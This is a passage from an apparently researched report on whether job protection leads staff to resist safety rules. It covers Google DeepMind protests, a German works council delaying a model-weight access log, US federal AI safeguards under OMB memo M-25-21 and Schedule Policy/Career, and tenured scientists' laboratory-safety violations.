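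He is claiming unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief, and whistleblowing detriment (mistreatment for raising a legally protected concern). Google replied that his account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that it would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with its policies. NDTV's *AI Engineer Says Google Fired Him After Protest Over Israel Deals* reports that the company concluded he had resigned, which he denies.

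If the tribunal accepts that Google dismissed him, it may have to separate his opinions from his conduct. Google could argue that he ignored instructions about how to communicate at work, and he could argue that the instructions were meant to silence him. Although he still lost his job, he has a forum where his employer must defend its reason for dismissing him, unlike the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed.

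Sofia Liguori, who worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, objected for about a year without losing her job. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that a senior manager refused to let her discuss Project Nimbus in a team meeting. The company also deleted links she had posted to articles containing the word "genocide", because it considered the language aggressive. In February 2026 she helped organise a protest outside the office.

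*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, by taking sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October. Her employment contract included a promise never to disparage the company, even after leaving. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to be fired, but that "being sued by Google is different".

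Unfair-dismissal law does not protect staff from that threat, because Google can sue over public criticism whether an employee resigns or is dismissed. Liguori spoke out anyway, and in early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. She won this concession through publicity, as Kokotajlo had at OpenAI, but Google kept the military contracts.

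### What a union could and could not change

If the unions win the ballot, Google will have to negotiate with them, but perhaps not about the contracts. According to Steinhorn, Google's legal position is that staff can bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which technologies they work on. Semafor also noted that British law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions. The right to refuse work might be easier to present as a working condition than a ban on selling to the Pentagon, because it concerns what an individual employee has to do.

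Google also makes important decisions outside London. DeepMind's leaders tried to win more autonomy from Google in 2021 and failed, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team. Speaking about military work, one employee told TIME, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more." Job protection can make an engineer in London hard to ignore in her own office without giving her any influence over a contract signed in California.

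The staff's strongest asset may be their scarcity. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing people it could not easily replace. However, employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. These accounts could both be true, since a company may be desperate to keep its best researchers but much less worried about losing a few other employees.

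A non-compete clause, which bars someone from joining a rival for a time after leaving, would weaken this position further. A rival would hire the engineer on £200,000 tomorrow, but if a clause kept her out of work for a year without pay, L would rise by £200,000 and her threat to leave would be less convincing. Even on full pay, she would spend a year away from a field that changes every few months. Employment law could protect her from unfair dismissal and still leave her with a weak outside option.

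These protests suggest that dismissal rules are not the main reason for success or failure. The revolt over Project Maven succeeded even though Google's American staff mostly worked at will, while London staff, who have had more protection, have so far won much less on military contracts. The comparison is rough, because thousands of people signed the Maven petition and Google now has more commercial reasons to seek military work. Protection has not removed the fear of speaking out either, since several of the DeepMind employees quoted in these reports would speak only anonymously.

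American protesters ran a greater risk in at least one case. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that Google fired US employees over protests against Project Nimbus in 2024, and Liguori said London had no internal movement at that time. Nobody can tell how much difference the law made without knowing how many people in each country protested in the same way.

### When a works council can delay a security measure

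Staff in some European countries can legally delay a safety measure. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them within the company. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires employers to get the council's agreement before introducing technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. A log used to protect a model's weights from theft would normally need the council's agreement, because it records which employee opened which file and when.

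In a hypothetical case, an AI company in Munich decides in March to log all access to its model weights, and its head of security wants the system running by April. She sends the works council a description of the system. The council supports protecting the weights but notices that the log would also show who works late and who takes long breaks. It asks the company to hide employees' names unless the system detects something suspicious, such as an engineer copying several hundred gigabytes at night.

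The head of security refuses because she thinks a careful thief would copy small amounts that trigger no alert. After two months of talks, the company takes the dispute to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair. The two sides can't agree on a chair, so a labour court appoints one. In July the chair casts the deciding vote for a compromise in which two people, one of them from the council, must approve any request to reveal a name. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement, and the company switches the log on in August, four months late.

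If the company had started logging in April without agreement, the council could have asked a court to stop it. The council knowingly delayed a safety policy, which counts as resistance even though the council acted lawfully and had a reasonable objection. The delay may have left the weights easier to steal for four months. But engineers who trust that nobody is using the log to count their hours have less reason to work around it by keeping copies of the weights elsewhere.

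The delay in this example comes from the council's right of consent. German law also makes council members especially hard to dismiss, which helps them use that right without fear. But protection from dismissal alone would not have stopped the company from switching on the log, because an engineer with a secure job and no right of consent could only have complained.

The council cannot block monitoring that a law specifically requires, although it may still negotiate over details the law leaves open. It can therefore delay a company's voluntary security policy more easily than a precise legal duty. Section 87's rule on monitoring also wouldn't apply to a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, unless the test software kept records on the engineers who ran it.

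### Reporting a breach of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. An engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe her report is true, and she can use her employer's internal channel or go directly to a public authority. She can go to the press only under narrower conditions, such as when the authority has failed to act or there is an imminent danger to the public. If her employer punishes her, the employer has to prove it had another justification. Unlike California's SB 53, the directive also covers contractors.

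The EU Whistleblower Directive doesn't cover DeepMind's staff in London, who have to rely on British whistleblowing law. If a DeepMind engineer in Munich told the authorities that the company kept no record of who accessed its model weights, her protection would depend on whether she reasonably believed that this broke the AI Act or another law the directive covers.

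## US federal agencies and the White House rules on government AI

US federal agencies are a good place to look for protected officials who resist an AI safety policy, because the White House sets rules on how agencies may use AI and most of the managers who carry them out have civil-service protection. In June 2026 President Trump removed that protection from about 8,000 officials, and his administration argued that protected staff were blocking the president's policies. The AI rules cover harm from the government's own use of AI, such as a wrongly refused benefit, but not the dangers of building more capable models.

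### What the White House requires

The first set of rules came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Young (2024), then OMB's director, issued them as memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. According to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2024), each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer, publish an inventory of its AI uses and apply minimum safeguards to any use that affected people's safety or rights. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the safeguards or stop using any system that lacked them, though OMB could give them up to another year.

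The Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025 but kept much of its content. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the new memo merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one called "high-impact". It kept the requirements for testing, impact assessments and monitoring, as well as the waiver procedure.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memo from the Executive Office of the President, defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. The memo lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition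 by police, decisions on who gets benefits, and the hiring and firing of federal employees. The memo does not apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its risk requirements.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency has to test it and write an impact assessment. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency also has to monitor the system, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight and let the public comment. People harmed by a decision should be able to get a human review and, where appropriate, appeal.

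Agencies had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer and 180 days to publish a compliance plan. They had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact systems had the required safeguards. An agency must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

### Three ways around the safeguards

An agency can lawfully avoid some or all of these safeguards in three ways, which leave different records.

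| Way around the safeguards | Who approves it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that a use on the presumed list is not high-impact | An "appropriate agency official", who must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing | A public summary, and OMB can ask for the decision |
| Run the system as a pilot | The Chief AI Officer, who certifies that it may go ahead | A central list inside the agency |
| Waive a requirement | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision | A report to OMB within 30 days, a public summary and a new certification every year |

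A waiver is the most visible of the three. To grant one, the Chief AI Officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can revoke a waiver at any time.

The other two leave more room for discretion. Suppose a benefits agency buys software that flags possibly fraudulent claims, and a clerk decides whether to suspend payments. Fraud detection is on the presumed list, but the programme manager could argue that the flag is not a principal basis for the decision because the clerk also considers several other things. That argument is hard to believe if the clerk suspends 98% of the flagged claims and almost none of the others. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the manager but would first have to learn how the clerk uses the flags.

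The manager could instead run the software as a pilot in two states. A pilot must be "of limited scale and duration", but the memo sets no maximum for either. It also requires the safeguards only "where practicable", which the manager is left to judge. An AI developer could similarly label an untested model a "research preview" and release it.

The number of waivers is therefore a poor measure of compliance. An agency that reports none may be following every rule, or its managers may have decided that few of its systems are high-impact.

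### Why agencies fall short

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that many agencies had trouble listing their AI systems. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of those 20 inventories contained gaps or errors. In July 2025 it reported that AI uses at 11 agencies had almost doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Officials told GAO that they struggled to comply with existing federal policies on generative AI, find enough technical staff and money, and keep their own rules up to date.

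Both reports came out before the April 2026 deadline, so they can't show whether agencies met it. They found that the work was growing quickly at agencies whose records were already incomplete. An official who leaves a system out of the inventory may also leave it out of the safety checks, even if nobody meant to avoid them.

Staff shortages could plausibly explain missed tests, and the government's leadership is partly responsible for the shortages. FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule* describes how the administration has dismissed employees, restructured agencies and encouraged people to resign. A manager who lost half her technical team in 2025 could miss the deadline even if she fully supported it.

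Unclear definitions can also cause a gap, because two honest officials could disagree about whether a fraud flag is a principal basis for suspending a payment.

A contract with a vendor may prevent an agency from seeing a system's code or training data. In that case, M-25-21 allows the agency to test the system by sending it questions and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results. A manager who blames the contract should be able to show that she tried these methods or explain why they would not work. If the contract forbids all testing, the agency probably made the mistake when it signed the contract.

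Unwillingness is the hardest explanation to document, because an official who dislikes the rules can truthfully tell an auditor that he is short of staff. That excuse would be less convincing if he had tested a new chatbot within a month but taken a year to test the fraud software that his director wanted to keep running.

A federal court found that officials had disregarded safeguards in a related case about data security rather than the AI memos. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a temporary body that Trump created to modernise technology and cut costs. In October 2026 a judge ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had broken privacy law by giving DOGE staff broad access to employee records. The judge wrote that "even the most rigorous procedures cannot secure compliance by those willing to disregard them". According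 to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*, OPM let 20 people into at least 14 systems, and some of them became administrators before they had finished the required security training. Some career database administrators temporarily lost their access.

OPM later found no evidence that DOGE staff had copied the plaintiffs' data out of its systems. Even so, a priority set by the president's order overrode the safeguards, and stricter enforcement against career staff would not have prevented that.

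### How often protected officials resist

Research on the civil service gives a better idea of whether protected officials resist policy in general. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), the political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates distinguished officials who work on a policy from those who withhold effort and those who actively undermine it. Using surveys of federal employees, researchers' observations of police officers on patrol, and data on social workers, they found that most officials worked hard most of the time and that sabotage was rare.

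Brehm and Gates found that officials' own preferences had the most influence on their effort, followed by those of their colleagues. Supervisors had fairly little influence, partly because they could not watch everyone. The threat of dismissal therefore looks like a weak way to get AI tests done. An agency might do better to hire people who believe in testing and put them on the same team. But federal employees were partly reporting on their own behavior, and few would admit to sabotage in a survey.

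In *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006), public administration scholar Rosemary O'Leary studied the exceptions, career officials who work against their superiors' wishes, often in secret. She called this "guerrilla government." In one case, government employees in Nevada worked with environmental groups to get more water for shrinking wetlands. In another, a forest supervisor in Indiana fought his own agency over off-road vehicles in a national forest.

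O'Leary's cases show that officials can resist for years without open defiance, by leaking information or cultivating allies outside the agency. She chose the cases because they were striking, so they don't show how common this is. Several of the officials were trying to protect something they thought their superiors were neglecting. An official who quietly gives a journalist the test results for a bad fraud detector would fit O'Leary's description at least as well as one who quietly skips the test.

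Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu measured a smaller effect in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023). They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to see whether each official's party held the presidency. They studied procurement officers, who manage government contracts, and compared the same officer's contracts under presidents of different parties. For example, a Democrat who kept her job when Obama left office went from politically aligned with the president to misaligned. Comparing each officer's contracts only with that officer's own removes the effect of fixed differences between officers, such as skill.

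Contracts overseen by misaligned officers had larger cost overruns, by about 8% of the average overrun. Spenkuch and his colleagues thought lower morale was the likely reason. An officer who has lost enthusiasm for her agency's mission may check invoices less carefully without meaning to undermine anyone.

This is the best of the three studies for measuring the cost of keeping officials who disagree with the president, but it can't show how much job protection contributes to that cost. All the officers were career officials, so the study couldn't compare them with similar officers whom the president could dismiss at will. An officer with less job security might work harder or become even more demoralised. The findings on contract costs also may not apply to AI testing, because an officer who dislikes the president may still agree with a rule against using untested software on the public.

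### The government's case for easier dismissal

The Trump administration created a job category, Schedule Policy/Career, to make career officials who influence policy easier to dismiss. It revives Schedule F, a plan from Trump's first term that President Biden cancelled. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management issued the final rule in February 2026 after receiving more than 40,000 public comments, about 94% of them opposed.

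Officials in the new category are at-will employees. They cannot appeal a suspension, demotion or dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which normally hears such appeals, and they cannot challenge their reclassification.

OPM director Scott Kupor made the government's argument in a post that FedScoop quoted, saying there were "many clear examples" of employees who "resist or slow-walk" the president's initiatives because they expect no repercussions. He told reporters that officials could disagree with the president but not undermine his priorities. The democratic part of this argument has some force, since voters can remove a president but not a career official who blocks his policies.

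Kupor's factual claim is weaker. FedScoop noted that he gave no evidence for suggesting that some career officials pursue their own policies. Spenkuch and his colleagues found that political disagreement increases cost overruns, but an 8% difference is far from evidence of widespread deliberate delay. Agencies could also dismiss protected officials for misconduct or poor performance before the rule, although the procedure was slow enough that a manager might decide against it.

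The rule initially covered far fewer employees than the roughly 50,000 OPM had estimated. On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order that moved about 8,000 employees, in more than 4,800 listed positions, into Schedule Policy/Career (Bednar, *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026). That is about 0.4% of the federal workforce. Agencies received instructions for the transfer and guidance that included a sample termination notice (Kupor, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, 2026). The order also directs agencies to look for more positions to transfer (Akin, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service (Trump EO Tracker)*, 2026).

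About 97% of the transferred positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale. Bednar found many managers, lawyers and budget analysts on the list, as well as some scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He thought the list focused more on agencies' internal operations than on making policy. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Demand Answers From Trump on Schedule Policy/Career* reports that the list includes chief information officers and people who set cybersecurity policy.

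An agency can make its chief information officer its Chief AI Officer as well, so some of the people who sign AI waivers may have lost their job protection. An engineer two or three grades below them who tests the fraud software probably still has hers. The order mostly affects officials who decide whether an untested system may run, and it would do little to discipline junior staff who run a test badly.

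### What opponents fear

Opponents argue that job protection lets officials report illegal conduct and give unwelcome advice. In July 2026, more than 50 members of Congress wrote to Trump that waste would go unreported if officials "can be fired for telling the truth". Max Stier, who leads the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, told FedScoop that the government could replace experts with political supporters who would do whatever the president wanted.

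OPM responds that the rule bans political discrimination and protects whistleblowers. But the rule changes who investigates whistleblowers' complaints of retaliation. Federal employees can normally take these complaints to the Office of Special Counsel, which is meant to be independent of their agency. Under the new rule, each agency handles complaints from its own Schedule Policy/Career staff. National Law Review's *Perspective- The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), an opinion article against the rule, points out that OPM's template gives the decision to the agency's general counsel or an equivalent official, who may be a political appointee.

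If a senior official reports that her agency started using the fraud software without an impact assessment, and she then loses her job, the lawyer who decides whether this was retaliation may have approved the software's launch. According to Federal News Network, OPM officials said she could still sue for retaliation in federal district court. That would give her an independent judge, but a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and the agency would not have to prove that it had a good reason for an ordinary dismissal.

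It may also be unclear whether she reported anything illegal. Federal law protects reports of a breach of a law, rule or regulation, and of a serious and specific danger to public safety. The agency could argue that an OMB memorandum is an internal instruction and therefore not a rule under that law. She would have a stronger case if using the software had also broken a privacy or discrimination law.

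### The rule in court

Several groups have challenged Schedule Policy/Career in court. Unions and a group representing environmental employees filed a combined complaint on 4 March 2026 (Democracy Forward, 2026). In another case, Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress allowed presidents to remove protection only from political appointees. The law refers to positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character, which the government interprets as including career staff. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* lists that case as ongoing.

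The plaintiffs also have a constitutional argument. Bednar explained that officials who already had job protection may have a legal property right in it, so the government could not take it away without notice and a hearing. He suspected that the administration had started with a short list of mostly senior jobs because that would be easier to defend, and that it would add more if it won. He hoped that lower courts would block the rule but expected the Supreme Court to be more hostile to the challenge.

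The administration has also dismissed people by claiming that the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution override civil-service law. A federal judge in New York rejected that argument in October (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December another judge allowed a former immigration judge to proceed with a similar challenge (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). If the Supreme Court eventually accepts the argument, the president may not need a special category to dismiss officials at will.

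Another new rule could affect many more employees. AFGE, a large federal employees' union, says the rule lets OPM declare current staff unsuitable, order their removal and hear their appeals itself. The union and its allies sued over the rule in August. Officials outside Schedule Policy/Career may therefore already feel less secure than the traditional procedures would suggest.

### Whether dismissal would get the tests done

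Making officials easier to dismiss could improve compliance with M-25-21 if their superiors wanted to enforce it. A Chief AI Officer who knew that the president cared about impact assessments would hesitate to approve a doubtful pilot. The threat of dismissal would work best for signed decisions, such as waivers, because it is clear who made them.

The leadership's interest in these safeguards is mixed. M-25-21 requires agencies to switch off systems that don't comply, a requirement the administration could have dropped when it replaced the Biden memo. But most of its opening pages urge agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes a White House fact sheet that describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An officer who blocks a popular system for lack of testing would be following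 the memo, but might be seen as failing to advocate for AI.

The p × q × L model shows what happens when superiors care more about launching a system than testing it. Suppose losing a federal job would cost a senior official $300,000, including part of her pension. If a manager skips a test, his superiors have a 30% chance of finding out. They would rarely punish him, so at-will employment raises his chance of dismissal if caught from 2% to only 5%, and his expected cost from $1,800 to $4,500. A reviewer who refuses to approve the untested system is certain to attract attention. If at-will employment raises her chance of dismissal from 2% to 20%, her expected cost rises from $6,000 to $60,000.

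The numbers are invented, and they would be very different if leaders cared about testing. But on the present evidence, removing job protection would probably lower compliance with the AI safeguards that slow a launch. It might raise compliance with the parts of the memo that leaders value more, such as publishing an AI strategy.

The officials who check on agencies are also vulnerable to dismissal. OMB receives the reports on waivers and can ask an agency why it decided that a system was not high-impact. Bednar counted 137 OMB positions on the June list. OMB has 518 employees, and its share of listed positions is one of the highest in the government. An OMB analyst who questions a waiver may now have less job protection than the agency manager who requested it.

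Researchers could test this prediction by comparing agencies before and after June 2026. They could track the waivers, pilots and high-impact decisions of Chief AI Officers who lost their job protection and of those who kept it. The comparison would be imperfect, because the administration chose whose protection to remove and may have picked officials it already distrusted. Researchers would also have to check some of the systems themselves, since an official afraid to refuse a launch might sign a poorly done impact assessment.

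## Tenured scientists and laboratory safety rules

Universities keep records that could be used to check whether staff with job protection follow safety rules less often. Inspectors record the breaches they find in laboratories, and only some of the scientists in charge have tenure. Like researchers at an AI company, these scientists are experts who do hazardous work under rules imposed from above. However, an inspector can spot a missing lab coat much more easily than a weak test of an AI model.

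Finding a breach does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. In December 2008 Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician at the University of California, Los Angeles, spilled a chemical that burns on contact with air. She was not wearing a lab coat and died of her burns 18 days later. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) recounts that inspectors had told the professor two months earlier that people in his laboratory were not wearing lab coats. The problem continued, and the safety staff did not follow up.

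### How an inspection finding travels

Much of the research on how scientists treat laboratory safety rules comes from studies of one private university in the eastern United States, which the researchers call "Eastern University". *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) describes how the university came to build a new safety system. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected the university for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations. The EPA and the university regarded all but one as minor. The serious one was that practices differed between departments and nobody could say who was responsible for what.

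The university avoided a trial by signing a consent decree, a negotiated settlement that committed it to designing a safety system for its laboratories. The EPA allowed five years for this instead of the usual six to twelve months, according to *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013). The system moved legal responsibility from safety specialists to the principal investigators, the scientists who run the laboratories. Each department also got a coordinator, sometimes shared with another department, to inspect laboratories and persuade scientists to correct problems.

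The decree required the university to describe the consequences of breaking the rules. The first draft was two pages long, but the final version grew to twelve after hundreds of hours of negotiation between academic leaders, a university lawyer, safety staff and people from the laboratories. Scientists feared that the system would automatically turn small lapses into serious cases, so their representatives pushed to allow discretion. The lawyer worried that the exceptions would "gobble up the rule", according to *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance* (2021), in which the American Chemical Society's safety division (DCHAS) reprints parts of the study.

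The laboratory's own safety representative, usually a student or laboratory manager, could be the first to find a problem. The representative checked the room every week and kept the results out of the central database. Twice a year, inspectors recorded what they saw and sent the principal investigator a report with instructions to fix any problems. The principal investigator might tell her students to wear goggles, and a follow-up inspection would check that they did. If a problem was more serious, the university could require a written plan or suspend the work. For very serious incidents, it could cut off research funds, close the laboratory or dismiss the people involved, but very few cases got that far.

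DCHAS's excerpts describe broken eyewash stations and fume hoods (ventilated cabinets for dangerous chemicals) that only the university's facilities office could repair, and that office was notoriously behind. A professor could fail the same inspection twice because she was waiting for a plumber. That failure would be slippage, and she probably wouldn't be responsible for it.

### The inspection records

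Basbug and colleagues analysed inspections of 236 laboratories in nine departments from 2006 to 2010. Tenured scientists ran 182 of them and untenured scientists ran 54. The researchers do not name the university, but it is very probably Eastern. It is in the same region, it also built its own system to meet EPA requirements, and the same two research grants supported the work.

The study measured non-compliance by the number of violations that inspectors recorded in a laboratory. They recorded 5,057 in total, or about 6.6 per observation, which appears to mean per laboratory per year. An untidy bench and a faulty fume hood each counted as one violation, so a laboratory with ten trivial violations counts as less compliant than one with two potentially fatal ones.

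The main analysis used a random-effects regression, which compares laboratories with one another while allowing for repeated observations of each one. In outline, the model is

violations = a + b × tenure + c × ln(funding) + other factors + laboratory effect + error.

Here b is the number of extra violations associated with tenure, and c measures the association with funding. The laboratory effect covers lasting differences between laboratories that the other factors don't explain. The model assumes these differences are unrelated to tenure and funding, which is a strong assumption because a scientist's ambition could affect all three.

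The table gives the results, with the funding estimates converted into the effect of doubling a laboratory's funding.

| What the model takes into account | Laboratories | Extra violations with tenure | Extra violations if funding doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure only | 236 | 2.3 | Not included |
| Also the scientist's background and publications, laboratory size, department and year | 170 | 2.9 | Not included |
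| Also research funding | 153 | −0.8 (not significant) | 0.5 |
| Also how often others cite the scientist | 55 | −2.1 (not significant) | 0.8 |

Tenured scientists have two or three more violations than untenured ones, a large difference given the average of 6.6, but the difference disappears once the model includes funding. Doubling a laboratory's funding is associated with only about half an extra violation, though some laboratories had many times more funding than others.

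A second analysis used fixed effects to compare each laboratory only with itself in other years, as Spenkuch and his colleagues did with procurement officers. Violations rose when funding did, but the result was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). The pattern was clearer when the researchers grouped laboratories by funding rank. Laboratories had 5.6 more violations when their funding was in the top 5% than when it was below the median.

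### Tenure, money and prestige

Basbug and colleagues conclude that a small group of well-funded, high-status, tenured scientists kept breaking safety rules despite repeated feedback. The evidence that funding played a role is fairly good, but the role of tenure is much less certain. Tenured scientists at this university also tended to have more funding (a correlation of 0.41), and the tenure effect appears only in the models that leave funding out.

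Tenure may still have an effect. With funding included, the 95% confidence interval for tenure runs from about six fewer violations to four more. That range includes the original estimate of 2.9, and the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction. Seventeen laboratories also dropped out between the two models because of missing data, which could have shifted the estimate. And if tenure helps scientists win grants, and grants lead to violations, controlling for funding removes part of tenure's effect.

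The link with funding also has more than one possible explanation. The researchers treat funding as a source of power, because a university depends on scientists who bring in money. But a large grant also lets a scientist hire more students than she has benches for, so a rich laboratory might have more violations because more people are handling more chemicals in the same room. DCHAS's excerpts list crowding as a common problem in inspections. The random-effects models account for the number of people in a laboratory but not for its floor space or the amount of hazardous material in it, and the fixed-effects models account for none of the three.

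Pressure to produce is another possible explanation. Chemistry faculty have to raise much of their own research money, and universities often prioritize funding and publications when deciding on promotion, salary and space, according to the National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014). This pressure could lead untenured scientists to neglect safety, since they have the most to lose from publishing little. Basbug and colleagues considered this possibility but expected tenured scientists at such a competitive university to feel the pressure too.

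The regressions also provide little evidence about how long problems lasted, because they show which laboratories had more violations, not whether a scientist fixed a particular problem after reading the report. The evidence that problems continued for years comes mostly from interviews with safety staff.

A better test of tenure would follow the same scientists through their tenure decisions. Suppose 30 scientists averaged five violations a year before getting tenure and seven afterwards, while colleagues still waiting for a decision stayed at five. If funding and crowding had not changed, tenure would be a likely cause. But tenure brings prestige and job protection at the same time, so even this comparison could not separate their effects.

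To separate the effects of job protection and status, researchers would need a natural experiment in which one changed without the other. For instance, a state legislature might make professors at public universities easier to dismiss without changing their titles or grants. If safety violations then fell at public universities but not at private ones nearby, job protection would be the best explanation. Basbug and colleagues used tenure to measure status rather than protection from dismissal, so they were not trying to separate the two.

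### Deny, dispute and delegate

The researchers used 105 interviews with coordinators and central safety staff to find out why problems persisted. The scientists who ignored inspection reports did so by what the researchers call denying, disputing and delegating.

Scientists who denied a problem did not accept that the safety rules were relevant to their work. One laboratory had the same safety findings for several years. Its coordinator would meet the safety representative, return a few weeks later and find nothing done. When the department's safety committee intervened, the scientist said he had kept getting the findings but "didn't think they were important". He became more cooperative after that, but the laboratory still needed prodding.

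Scientists who disputed a finding accepted that rules existed but rejected the report. They might say that the waste containers were not that full, or that an experiment did not require lab coats. One professor sent a coordinator a long email saying that the problems were not in his laboratory. The coordinator called the email "a little bit vicious".

Delegating safety work is harder to criticise, because a busy scientist has good reasons to let someone else order the first-aid kits. It becomes a problem when the scientist ignores whether the work gets done. One professor with a prestigious chair, whom a coordinator described as "sort of untouchable", left everything to a laboratory manager who put safety training at the bottom of his list.

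Scientists who disputed a finding were objecting openly, and some of them may have been right. Denial is harder to classify. Someone who never read the report has neglected it rather than resisted it, but that excuse is less convincing after several years of identical reports. The researchers interviewed safety staff but not the scientists, so these accounts give only one side, like most of those that AI ethics staff give of product managers. The researchers could not say how common each response was.

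The researchers explain this behaviour with a psychological theory that powerful people concentrate on their main goals and give less attention to everything else. On this account, the scientists are thinking about their next paper rather than calculating that nobody can fire them. Making them easier to dismiss might get their attention, but so might anything else that interrupted their research.

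Tenure may also protect scientists by making the people who check them less willing to challenge them. A senior administrator explained why staff struggled to get reluctant professors to comply, and the researchers interpreted this to mean that staff saw tenure as putting professors beyond criticism. A coordinator who believes that may stop pressing a professor to comply, even when the rules allow her to continue. She may also record fewer problems in an important professor's laboratory, so the inspection data would understate his violations.

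Job protection is also very uneven within a laboratory. A professor may have tenure, which protects him if he objects to a dangerous practice. The technician who works with the chemicals may have little job security and depend on the professor for a reference, so he lacks that protection if he objects to something dangerous the professor does. One coordinator thought students would be happy to get involved in safety but found it difficult without the professor's support.

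### How rank changes the view of an inspector

People at different ranks see the same safety rules differently. *Governing Inside the Organization* (Gray and Silbey, 2014) combined three studies from the United States and Canada. For the first, Gray worked for five months in a unionised Canadian factory that made steel and car parts, and spent more than 1,000 hours observing his colleagues. The second used interviews with 158 truck drivers at three truck stops, and the third used interviews and six years of fieldwork on university laboratories.

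Researchers found that people saw regulators (government inspectors or the university's own safety staff) as threats, allies or obstacles. Professors, who had a lot of expertise and independence but little contact with regulators, saw them as obstacles to research. Laboratory technicians saw them as threats, and safety officers, who dealt with them often, saw them as allies. Graduate students expressed all three views.

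The differences corresponded to people's independence, expertise and contact with regulators. *How Do Industry Insiders View Regulations?* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) describes a talk in which Silbey particularly emphasized contact. If she is right, researchers at an AI company who regularly work with outside evaluators might resent them less than colleagues who only receive their reports do.

Two comparisons in the study suggest that job security doesn't explain these attitudes. Unionized factory workers saw regulators as a threat, as the technicians did, even though union contracts usually make dismissal difficult. Truckers who owned their vehicles had no employer to dismiss them, yet they described regulators in the same mix of ways as company drivers did. These comparisons are loose because the jobs differed in many other ways.

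Some secure workers at the factory also used their position to promote safety. Senior union members could bid for a particular job, and managers could not then move them elsewhere and replace them with someone more obedient. Managers and inspectors were more likely to listen to these workers than to junior ones.

Gray and Silbey hypothesize that people who see regulators as an obstacle break more rules, but they did not measure this and leave it for others to test. The hypothesis fits the finding that some professors ignored inspection reports, though a professor can resent a safety rule and still follow it.

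### What can go down the drain

Coordinators at Eastern could not dismiss these professors and had to win them over. From 2001 to 2007, a research team observed the new system by attending meetings, working in laboratories, and interviewing staff and scientists. Huising and Silbey used this material to trace how the coordinators handled more than 30 practical questions about the rules.

Safety specialists gave conflicting answers about what scientists could pour down a laboratory sink, and some scientists poured chemicals away because they believed that a machine in the basement purified the waste. The coordinators compared notes every week, asked scientists and plumbers, and eventually learned that some buildings did have treatment tanks, but renovations had disconnected or removed others. Scientists who moved to a new building had kept their old habits and taught them to their students.

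The coordinators then wrote a single list of 11 categories of substance that were safe to pour away, and the university put it above the sinks. The specialists objected that no single list could be right for every laboratory. The coordinators agreed but thought that having a rule everyone could understand and follow mattered more than precision. They made exceptions for laboratories with their own treatment equipment.

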